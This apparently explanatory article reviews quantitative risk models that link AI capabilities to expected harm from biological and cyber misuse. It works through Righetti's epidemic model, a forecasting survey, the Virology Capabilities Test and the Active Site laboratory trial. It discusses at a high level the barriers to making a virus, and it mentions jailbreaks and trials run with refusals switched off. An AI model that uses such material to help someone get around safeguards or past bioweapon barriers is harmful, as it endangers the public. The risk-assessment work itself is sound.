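# Published risk models linking AI capabilities to harm from biological and cyber misuse, 2024 to 2026

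## From test scores to estimates of harm

A risk model for AI misuse uses an explicit chain of quantities to estimate, from what an AI system can do, how much harm to expect from people who use it with bad intent. The models published between 2024 and 2026 cover biological misuse, in which someone makes and releases a pathogen, and cyber misuse, in which someone breaks into computers to steal, extort or destroy. Most of them come from GovAI and SaferAI, two non-profit organisations that study AI policy and AI risk, and from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and experienced forecasters. AI companies already test their systems for dangerous abilities, but test scores don't measure the deaths and damage that misuse could cause. Developers need estimates of that harm because, under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, those with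 the most advanced models are expected to state in advance which risks they accept.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI system can carry out, or help a person carry out, a task that an attacker would need to complete. Some are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that the system works through alone. Others are trials in which some people attempt a task with the system and others attempt it without it.

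OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) describes an early trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, while the other half also had GPT-4. Specialists marked the written answers for accuracy on a ten-point scale. Average scores were higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a trial of this size could detect only very large effects.

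Even if a larger trial had confirmed the 0.88 points, OpenAI could not have said what the result meant for public safety. The company wrote that translating such results into a threshold for risk "turns out to be difficult", and it called for research into how much extra access to information would merit concern. The trial covered only written answers, not laboratory work. Yet OpenAI suspected that laboratory access and practical expertise were larger obstacles than information, because bioterrorism had stayed rare even though much dangerous information could already be found through a web search.

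Harm depends on who tries to cause it, how often they try, what other obstacles they face and how much damage a successful attempt does. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves". The same capability can matter a great deal when one actor has it and hardly at all when another does. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno gives the example of an AI system that explains uranium enrichment to someone who has no centrifuges. A state with a civilian nuclear industry might gain something from the same explanation.

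### The general formula

Most of the published models are elaborations of one product:

*expected annual harm = number of attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

"Expected" here means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the three terms as the frequency of the events that start an attack, the probability that the whole sequence runs to its end, and the size of the resulting harm. Modellers usually split the terms further. They calculate the number of attempts as the number of attackers times the number of attempts each one makes, and they break the probability of success into a chain of steps, each with its own probability given that the earlier steps have worked.

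The baseline is the risk without the AI capability in question. For example, a hypothetical type of cyberattack is attempted 100 times a year. Each attempt has three steps, with success rates of 50%, 20% and 10%, so 1% of attempts succeed. Each success costs the victim $10 million, so the baseline is 100 × 1% × $10 million, or $10 million a year.

If an AI system then doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate of the hardest step from 10% to 30%, the overall success rate triples and the product becomes 200 × 3% × $10 million, or $60 million a year. Uplift, in the sense of added risk, is the difference between the two products, or $50 million. (Researchers also use the word for the increase in what an attacker can do, such as the 0.88 points in OpenAI's trial.) The doubling alone would have added $10 million and the tripling alone $20 million, so adding the two effects separately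 would underestimate the uplift by $20 million. Uplift also depends on which step the AI system helps with. The easiest step already works half the time, so even perfect help with it could at most have doubled the overall success rate.

An expected annual loss doesn't show whether the harm comes from frequent small events or rare large ones. Six thefts of $10 million each come to $60 million a year, and so does a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $60 billion disaster, but few governments would treat the two alike. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts that the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer faced this problem in 1967, when he drew a curve of acceptable accident probabilities. He believed that the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so he bent the curve to make the acceptable probability of large accidents disproportionately low.

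### Estimates, ranges and averages

Records of past incidents can supply some of the inputs, but for AI-assisted attacks the records are thin or missing, so modellers turn to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates, with ranges, from specialists. In a common version, each participant first answers alone, giving a best guess and lower and upper bounds. Participants then read one another's figures and reasons, discuss them and answer again, and the organisers combine the final answers mathematically. The discussion lets participants clear up misread questions and share evidence, and they don't have to agree. Some panels also include superforecasters, generalists with a documented record of accurate forecasts.

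To link a test score to harm, the organisers ask what share of attackers would get past a given step if an AI system could solve problems up to a given level of difficulty. The score then serves as a key risk indicator, a measurable value that sets a quantity in the risk model. The answers are still judgements, and people can disagree even when they use the same formula. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites two earlier analysts of nuclear terrorism, Bunn and Mueller, who used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions.

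Multiplying uncertain inputs produces a much more uncertain estimate. If each with-AI figure in the invented example could be off by a factor of four in either direction, the ranges would be 50 to 800 attempts, a success rate of 0.75% to 12%, and $2.5 million to $40 million per success. The three lowest values multiply to just under $1 million a year and the three highest to more than $3.8 billion. Neither product is a sensible summary, because all three inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

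Monte Carlo simulation combines the ranges by repeated random sampling. A computer draws one value at random from each of the three ranges, multiplies them, stores the result, and repeats this thousands of times. If each range holds 90% of the probability, the values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the draws are independent, the middle 90% of the results runs from about $5 million to about $660 million. This is a 90% credible interval, meaning that the modeller, given the model and its inputs, assigns a 90% probability to the true value lying inside it. Each input spans a factor of 16, and the result spans a factor of about 120. The interval covers only the uncertainty that the modeller put in, so it does not account for anything important that the formula leaves out.

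The median of the draws is $60 million, but the mean is about $174 million because a small number of very large results pull it up. The top 5% of draws account for more than two-fifths of the total. Misuse estimates tend to be skewed in this way because harm cannot fall below zero but can exceed the central guess a hundredfold. Expected annual harm is a mean, so comparing one model's median with another's mean may suggest a threefold disagreement even when the models agree.

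A lack of data alone also raises the mean. If the harm per success were known to be exactly $10 million, the median in the example would stay at $60 million, but the mean would drop to about $122 million. A modeller who widens a range out of caution therefore raises the estimate of expected harm.

To estimate uplift, a simulation should calculate the products with and without AI within each draw and subtract the second from the first, because the two share inputs. If each draw were instead compared with a fixed baseline of $10 million, about one in nine would show AI reducing the harm, often only because the draw contained a low value for harm per success. That same value would have reduced the baseline too.

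The assumption that the inputs are independent is harder to defend. Attacks that succeed more often attract more attackers, which lengthens the upper tail of the harm estimate, but victims who lose money spend more on defence, which shortens it. Modellers can in principle include such links, but they would have to estimate the strength of each, and the number of possible links grows quickly with the number of inputs. Jackson and colleagues count ten pairs of inputs in a model with five inputs and 45 in a model with ten.

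### Origins of the approach

In May 2024, four months after OpenAI's remark about thresholds, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to the copy of the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they had chosen them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds. A day later, 27 nations and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds of their own, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

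The commitments were voluntary and let companies define the thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. Murray and colleagues observe that the companies' safety frameworks use capabilities. The thresholds are usually qualitative, so readers can disagree about how much uplift a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" requires. Murray and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

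AI risk modellers look to nuclear power as a precedent when they ask whether such numbers are attainable. Early attempts to estimate the probability of a reactor disaster went badly. In the 1960s, Wellock writes, one contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission could say only that a reactor would have a major accident at most once in 500 years of operation, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another estimate, far more optimistic, implied that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The commission published neither. In 1972 it turned to Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, who proposed using fault trees, diagrams that break an accident down into chains of component failures whose probabilities might be estimated from operating data. The resulting study, known as WASH-1400, appeared in 1975.

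WASH-1400 was harshly criticised. In *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Wellock writes that the report's executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with far more confidence than the data justified. An outside review praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and in 1979 the regulator disavowed the summary. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. WASH-1400 had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both contributed to the accident. The method slowly regained acceptance and became a standard tool of nuclear regulation.

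Researchers who now imitate WASH-1400 value it mainly for stating its assumptions explicitly, which let critics challenge them one at a time and later studies correct them. But the study's worst fault was that it understated its own uncertainty. The analogy between reactors and AI also has limits. Jackson and colleagues point out that the classical methods assume analysts can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which is not possible for general-purpose AI systems. Attackers, unlike reactor components, might also change their plans when defenses are strengthened.

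### The published models

The models differ mainly in the evidence of capability they use and in how they measure harm. SaferAI's pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), used Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises. The nine full cyberattack models that followed, presented in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett and colleagues, 2025), added a second benchmark, BountyBench. For GovAI, Righetti modelled epidemics caused by lone attackers, and Halstead and Righetti (2025) modelled destructive computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine. The Forecasting Research Institute contributed a survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*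 (2026) derives capability thresholds from estimates of expected harm and takes account of how the developer makes a model available.

| Authors or title | Date | Domain | Capability input | Harm output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues, pilot | March 2025 | Cyber | Hardest Cybench task a model can solve | Probability of success at one attack step |
| Williams and colleagues | July 2025 | Biological | AI abilities described in survey questions | Yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic |
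| Righetti | 2025 | Biological | Results of trials with science graduates; expert ratings of plans | Expected deaths per year |
| Halstead and Righetti | 2025 | Cyber (worms) | Hypothetical test results | Economic damage |
| Barrett and colleagues | December 2025 | Cyber | Cybench and BountyBench scores | Economic damage per year |
| *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* | July 2026 | Cyber and biological | Benchmark scores and other indicators, with release condition | Expected harm |

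## A model of epidemics caused by lone attackers

Righetti's GovAI model covers only attacks in which a single person, or a group of up to five acting without orders from a state or a terrorist organisation, makes a known virus and releases it to cause an epidemic. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a contagious disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. His central estimate is that AI systems with two specific capabilities would raise the yearly probability of such an epidemic from 0.15% (about once in 670 years) to about 1% (about once in 95 years) if nobody added safeguards.

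He chose contagious diseases because other biological attacks have killed few people. Between 1970 and 2019, terrorists using biological agents, mostly anthrax, salmonella and ricin, killed nine people. He chose lone attackers because they are among the least able to succeed today. Skilled individuals and moderately funded groups may already be able to make such a virus, so AI would add less to what they can do.

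### Three barriers

Making a virus takes laboratory skills that people usually learn through practice and from mentors. An attacker also has to obtain materials and work for months without attracting attention. The virus then has to spread once released, and even professional scientists struggle to predict which viruses will. Righetti rates the first and third barriers as hard and the second as medium. He thinks AI could lower all three, through capabilities he calls "AI Lab Coach", "AI Ops Coach" and "Virus Discovery", respectively.

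Each has a capability threshold, which he defines as the result of a test:

- **Laboratory work.** A randomised trial finds that AI enables 10 percentage points more science graduates to make an influenza virus within three months. (Science graduates here are people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.)
- **Planning.** Graduates spend two weeks writing an attack plan with AI, and judges appointed by the US national security community give the plans an average of seven out of nine, or "satisfactory". In an earlier study by the research institute RAND, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5, or "problematic".
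- **Virus discovery.** A team of experts uses AI to produce a design that most of a similar panel thinks likely to cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19.

The laboratory trial would give 100 graduates access to a basic laboratory, a budget of $100,000 and a cash incentive to succeed. The control group could use the internet and AI models of roughly 2023 quality, while the other group would have the best current models with their refusals switched off. The outcome would depend on very few people. With 50 graduates in each group, and success rates of 1% in the control group and 11% in the other, the likely result is one or no successes in the control group and five or six in the other. A result of five against none would narrowly miss the usual standard of statistical significance.

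### Six parameters

The model multiplies six quantities: the number of people who can afford the equipment, the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, the rate at which people try, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. The first four have separate values for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, science graduates and everyone else. The table uses the rounded values from Righetti's summary, and an arrow marks each value he changes when AI crosses the laboratory and planning thresholds.

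| Parameter | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Releases that become epidemics | 20% | 20% | 20% |
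| Average deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The first row has the strongest evidence. Righetti started from US statistics on degrees, counted the graduates still of working age, and gave less weight to older degrees. He then estimated how many of these people could spend the $10,000 to $100,000 that equipment might cost. To get a world total, he multiplied the US figures by about four, in line with the US share of the world's wealth, graduates and research.

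Laboratory success was much harder to estimate. When he wrote, he knew of no public study that had measured how well non-experts do this kind of laboratory work, so he relied on expert judgement. The research organisation Active Site has since run a trial to measure this. Twelve specialists in an earlier study had put the chance of success at 0% to 5% for novices and 55% to 75% for highly skilled individuals. The survey by Williams and colleagues implied about 1% for science graduates and 11% for biology PhDs. He settled on 1% and 20% respectively, with ranges of 0.1% to 4% and 5% to 50%.

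These rates depend on how long attackers keep trying. Righetti inferred from case studies of past plots and from the survey that about half of the remaining attackers give up each time the length of the effort doubles. Of 100 people who put in a month, 32 would still be trying after three months, 16 after six and eight after a year. The median expert in the survey gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Most of the predicted successes therefore come from the few who try for at least a year.

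AI could change this by speeding up the work. In Righetti's example, ten people are willing to try for one month, which gives each a 10% chance of success. Two of them would continue for three months, raising their chance to 50%. The expected number of successes is 1.8. If AI lets everyone fit three months of attempts into one, the expected number rises to five, even though nobody is willing to try for longer.

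The same reasoning weakens the link between the trial and the model. Participants have a cash incentive to keep going for three months, but his curve implies that only a third of attackers would last that long. He still adds the full 10 points to the graduates' success rate. Attackers who persist for more than three months might gain more than the trial would show, which would partly make up for the smaller gains of those who quit sooner.

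The report's summary tables mislabel the value in the third row as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped". The text defines it as the share who get through, and the calculations use it that way. For the two less skilled groups, the report gives this share as 33% in the summary, 26% in the detailed tables and 50% in the text. As evidence, Righetti cites a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 45% succeeded. Among individuals who sought biological agents, ten of 48 succeeded. He adjusted his own figures upwards because anyone who has mastered the laboratory work is probably more capable or more determined than the average plotter.

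This row stays the same when AI crosses the planning threshold. Righetti assumes that the benefit of better plans roughly cancels out because the people AI brings to this stage are less able on average than those who would have reached it without AI. The judges' scores help define his scenario but do not otherwise affect its numbers.

### The calculation by hand

In the model, about 20,100 biology PhDs (150,000 × 20% × 67%) could make a virus and overcome the practical obstacles without AI. If 0.3 per million of them try each year, the expected number of releases is 0.006 a year. The same calculation applies to the other groups.

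| Group | Capable people, baseline | Releases per year, baseline | Capable people, with AI | Releases per year, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 20,100 | 0.0060 | 40,200 | 0.0121 |
| Science graduates | 66,000 | 0.0020 | 726,000 | 0.0436 |
| Everyone else | 66,000 | 0.0007 | 660,000 | 0.0132 |
| Total | 152,100 | 0.0087 | 1,426,200 | 0.0688 |

One release in five becomes an epidemic, so the yearly probability is about 0.17% without AI and 1.4% with it. Righetti reports 0.15% and 1.05%. Part of the gap comes from the inconsistent third row: with 26% in place of 33%, the results are 0.16% and 1.1%. (With 50% they would be 0.20% and 2.0%.)

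The rest arises mainly because he reports the medians of a Monte Carlo simulation, while several of the rounded inputs are closer to the means of their ranges. For example, the laboratory success rate for PhDs ranges from 5% to 50%, with a logarithmic midpoint of 16% and a mean of about 20%. The same effect appears when he adds virus discovery, which raises the chance that a release becomes an epidemic from 20% to 30%. In a hand calculation, this would raise the yearly probability by half, but the reported median rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%. The new range for that chance is 10% to 60%, with a logarithmic midpoint of about 24%.

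In the hand calculation, PhDs account for 70% of expected releases at baseline. With AI, their share falls to 18%, and science graduates account for 63%. Only a third of the increase in expected releases follows directly from the trial result, a 10-point gain for graduates. The rest depends on the further assumptions that AI would also double PhDs' success rate, multiply everyone else's by ten, and double the rate at which people in the two less skilled groups try.

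Righetti makes the last assumption because more people might attempt an attack if they knew that AI made success more likely. Without this assumption, the hand-calculated probability with AI would be 0.8% instead of 1.4%, so nearly half of the uplift depends on it. One of the reviewers who re-estimated the model considered raising the attempt rates but decided this was "too speculative". In Righetti's own simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

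### Deaths, dollars and the reviewers' estimates

Eleven reviewers gave their own estimates in March and April 2025. Six were specialists in biology, biosecurity or terrorism, and five were superforecasters. The table gives medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Baseline | Laboratory and planning thresholds crossed | Virus discovery as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, yearly probability | 0.15% (0.02%–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15%–12.75%) | 1.3% (0.17%–14.6%) |
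| Righetti, expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 52,000 (4,000–985,000) |
| All reviewers, yearly probability | 0.1% (0.01%–1%) | 0.6% (0.1%–3.3%) | – |
| All reviewers, expected deaths per year | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) | – |
| The six experts, expected deaths per year | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) | 68,000 (3,000–1.1 million) |

Virus discovery affects Righetti's estimate mostly by making an epidemic larger. He raises the average death toll per epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million, and his summary rounds the resulting total to 50,000 deaths a year.

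Righetti's headline death estimates are medians, which are lower than the model's means. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths rather than his 2,000 because the 2.5 million is a mean and the 2,000 is a median. If the simulated values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, his published ranges imply means of roughly 8,000 to 9,000 deaths a year at baseline and 60,000 to 80,000 with AI, at least four times his medians.

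Righetti converts the uplift to dollars by multiplying the 12,000 additional deaths by $8.75 million, a value that US government agencies use when deciding how much to spend on preventing a death. The result is about $100 billion a year, which in his view is enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. With virus discovery, it is about $440 billion. He also lists an estimate of $3 million per death, based on data from richer and poorer countries, which would reduce the $100 billion to $36 billion. Economic damage from a pandemic would add only about $7 billion.

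The reviewers' agreement with these results supports them less than it appears to. The reviewers read a draft containing Righetti's estimates and reasoning before giving their own, so his figures may have anchored theirs. He chose the experts from people he could reach, although he sought out differing views. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters because they had done well in the larger survey. Individual reviewers also disagreed widely, although the medians were similar. For some parameters, one reviewer's entire 90% range lay above another's. The experts' medians are also not fully consistent with one another. With AI, their median probability of an epidemic triples from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median expected deaths rise by only 40%.

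### How often people would try

The attempt rate counts people who would put at least a month of serious effort into causing an epidemic. No attacker is known to have caused one, so Righetti looked for comparable behaviour. One database lists 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which terrorists pursued biological agents other than toxins. A colleague who reviewed the historical cases judged that perhaps two or three since 1970 involved people with science degrees who would have tried to cause an epidemic if they could. Righetti also looked at mass shootings, serial killings, suicides by airline pilots and plots to kill US presidents.

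The main text and the appendix are inconsistent about what these comparisons imply. In the appendix, 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War amount to one per 400 million adults per year. The main text gives the rate as 32 per 400 million, which is 32 times as high. The appendix's conclusion is that a given person has about a one in a billion chance of making a serious attempt in a given year, with a range from one in 50 million to one in five billion. But the model's rate for science graduates is 0.03 per million, or one in 33 million, which is above that range.

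The choice of rate affects the uplift far more than the baseline. If the appendix's rate applied to the two less skilled groups, and doubled as before with AI, the hand-calculated probability would be 0.12% at baseline and 0.3% with AI. The uplift would shrink from about 1.2 percentage points to less than 0.2.

A higher rate might still be right, because public records miss attempts that fail early or that the police don't disclose. Righetti counted about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or one every three years, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Even so, the model's rates imply two or three serious attempts to cause an epidemic worldwide every year, nearly all by people who lack the skills. With only 13 recorded cases in three decades, those rates can be right only if most attempts leave no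 public trace.

At baseline, the most important number is the attempt rate for biology PhDs, which Righetti sets at ten times the rate for science graduates. He argues that specialists are more aware that an attack is possible and more likely to think they would succeed, citing Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher suspected of sending the anthrax letters of 2001. Four reviewers argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to turn to violence, and two argued the opposite.

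### Whether an outbreak would spread, and how many would die

Righetti estimates a 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic, with a range of 10% to 40%. He multiplies a 40% chance that at least one known virus design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design and an 80% chance that it then spreads. This gives 16%, which he rounds up to 20%. He gives few details about these numbers because the subject is sensitive.

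The range is too narrow for that reasoning. A suitable known design either exists or doesn't, and the answer is the same for every attacker. If none exists, almost no release would cause an epidemic, and if one does, about 40% would. His own figures make it more likely that none exists, but his range starts at 10%, which excludes that case. The average risk could still be about right. The experts and superforecasters in the larger survey also disagreed on this question, with one cluster confident that a suitable design exists and another confident that it doesn't.

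The model's death toll comes from studies of natural epidemics. Most of the sources Righetti compares put the average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, and much of that is due to a small chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100 million. Excluding those extreme cases lowers the average to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. Natural epidemics may also be a poor guide to deliberate ones. An attacker could look for a deadlier virus, but might have to settle for one that is easy to make. One reviewer thought biologists could cause a hundred or a thousand times as much harm as science graduates, although the model gives every group the same death toll. Another pointed out that scientists who knew the virus's genetic sequence from the start could develop a vaccine faster.

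### What the model leaves out

The model excludes states, terrorist organisations, laboratory accidents and weapons that don't spread from person to person. Righetti therefore suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI with these capabilities. That holds only if the estimate for lone attackers is not too high, which is uncertain given the problems with the attempt rate.

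Leaving out safeguards raises the model's risk estimates. The scenarios are meant to show the value of safeguards, so they assume that attackers can use a capable AI system without restriction. Developers can filter dangerous material out of training data, block harmful requests or limit access, and governments can require stricter checks on synthetic DNA orders. Righetti expects such measures to reduce the risk substantially, but none of the model's six parameters represents the share of attackers who would get past a developer's safeguards. To apply the model to a protected system, a developer would have to add that parameter and find evidence for it.

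### The dispute over hands-on skill

Some researchers doubt that AI advice would get novices through the laboratory work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published evidence and concluded that the language models then available did not pose an immediate risk. Of the four language-model studies it examined, the one that reported the clearest potential for uplift had not compared AI with an ordinary internet search. RAND's study, with 45 participants, did make that comparison and found no statistically significant difference. OpenAI's trial also found none. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but did not publish enough detail to show whether the result was significant.

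Like OpenAI, Peppin and colleagues stress that information alone is not enough for an attack. They knew of no study that had measured how better access to information affects the later steps, and they recommend analysing the whole chain from intention to release. Righetti models this chain, but bases most of the steps on judgement rather than measurement.

The specialists Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly about how much practical skill matters. Those who consider it a serious barrier said that published instructions rarely work the first time in a new laboratory, and that new students need months to carry out the procedures even under supervision. They also pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out a nerve gas attack in 1995. The cult had money and trained scientists but failed to make biological weapons, and one study attributes part of that failure to a lack of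 hands-on experience.

Other specialists replied that most such examples date from the 1980s and 1990s. Since then, ready-made kits and video tutorials have simplified many laboratory techniques, and AI models already answer questions that virologists wrote to be obscure to outsiders. Talent also varies, so an average novice's failure is weak evidence that the most gifted would fail. Righetti agreed with the US National Academies, which judged in a 2018 report that someone with fairly common laboratory skills could recreate a known virus.

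The two sides disagree less about the present risk than about how AI will change it. Peppin and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. Righetti's median is 89,000, but his range starts at 23,000 and so includes that estimate. Peppin and colleagues also write that it would be "irresponsible" to dismiss the possibility that AI could increase the risk in future. Their evidence on language models comes mostly from small studies of written answers and plans, and from systems of 2023 and early 2024, which were far weaker than those of 2026. It therefore can't show whether a newer model could guide someone through the laboratory work.

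If a lack of hands-on skill did stop nearly all novices, most of the modelled uplift would disappear. If AI raised science graduates' success rate by one percentage point instead of ten and changed nothing else, the hand-calculated probability of an epidemic would rise only from 0.17% to 0.21% a year. The objection applies less to biology PhDs, who already have laboratory experience. Righetti assumes that AI would double their success rate, which by itself would raise the probability to 0.29% a year.

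## Forecasts of biological risk and the laboratory trial that tested them

The survey by Williams and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute supplied some of the laboratory success rates in Righetti's model. Its participants also directly estimated the kind of probability that his model calculates step by step. The 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to as much as 1.5% on the assumption that AI had gained certain abilities by early 2026.

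### The 2025 survey

Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one of the two. They included faculty members from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks. The superforecasters had qualified through strong results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

Besides the baseline, participants forecast the risk in 13 scenarios, each assuming that AI had reached a certain level of ability. The 1.5% figure comes from a scenario in which AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Some other scenarios produced similar increases. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% in a scenario where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts'.

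The troubleshooting test got the higher figure, which is odd because a world in which half of non-experts can make influenza virus sounds more dangerous than one in which an AI system answers difficult questions well. The gap may be noise, since each figure is the median of a few dozen answers. Participants may also have taken the test result as a sign of fast AI progress in general. Most of them did not expect AI to match a top team until after 2030, so they could have reasoned that a system that did so by early 2026 would have other dangerous abilities by 2028. In that case, only part of the increase to 1.5% comes from the ability that the test measures.

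The experts thought that two sets of safeguards could together remove about nine-tenths of the added risk in the influenza scenario, lowering their median forecast from 1.25% to 0.4%. Developers would have to keep the weights of the most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, prompts that get around their refusals. Major economies would also have to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The estimate doesn't apply if anyone can download an equally capable model.

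These figures are close to Righetti's estimate, which rises from 0.15% to about 1%, but the two estimates are for different events. The survey's threshold for deaths is ten times as high as his, but its question covers any human cause, not only lone attackers. The estimates also aren't independent, because Righetti co-wrote the survey.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The troubleshooting test in the survey was the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology laboratories. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 expert virologists helped develop its 322 multiple-choice questions. A question can have more than one correct answer, which makes guessing harder. The questions exclude explicitly hazardous material but still test knowledge that an attacker would need.

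The test is difficult even for experts, who averaged 21.1% on the questions that don't require images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the AI company Reflection. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, did better than 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties.

Williams and colleagues worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that had helped to create the test, to compare o3 with the five teams. It matched the best one. This happened within months of the survey, although most participants had expected it after 2030. AI had probably also reached the level set for long written answers about biological threats, one of the other abilities that most experts had expected to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

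Taken literally, the result raised the experts' estimate for 2028 from 0.3% to 1.5%. Whether that increase was justified depends on how much an AI model that scores well on such a test helps an untrained person in a real laboratory, and in early 2025 there was almost no evidence about that.

### The Active Site trial

Earlier trials had mostly tested written plans. In 2024, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published trials, gives a p-value of 0.64 for the difference between the two groups. If the language model had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about two times in three. The paper also lists two small laboratory trials from 2025. One by Anthropic,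 with eight people, found no evidence of uplift. The results of the other, with five people in each group, favoured AI, but the trial was too small to be conclusive.

The first large laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025 at Active Site, a non-profit research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They reported the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with Righetti as one of the two senior authors.

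The trial randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the best current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. Everyone had taken a four-hour course on using AI before the assignment. The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no written procedures, and had to work out which materials to use. Assessors who didn't know which group a sample came from decided whether it met the standard.

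Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial, because together they resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. For these, participants had to keep human cells growing over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. That virus can't multiply by itself and is generally considered easier to make than influenza. The other two tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring RNA. The table gives success rates from the paper and from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary of the trial.

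| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks, but the difference was far from statistically significant. The AI group did better on most other measures. It had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The difference in success rates for growing cells was statistically significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%), but narrowly missed significance among all 153 participants.

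Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that very few people had completed the harder tasks, so it is weaker evidence than their preregistered comparison.

### What a trial of this size can rule out

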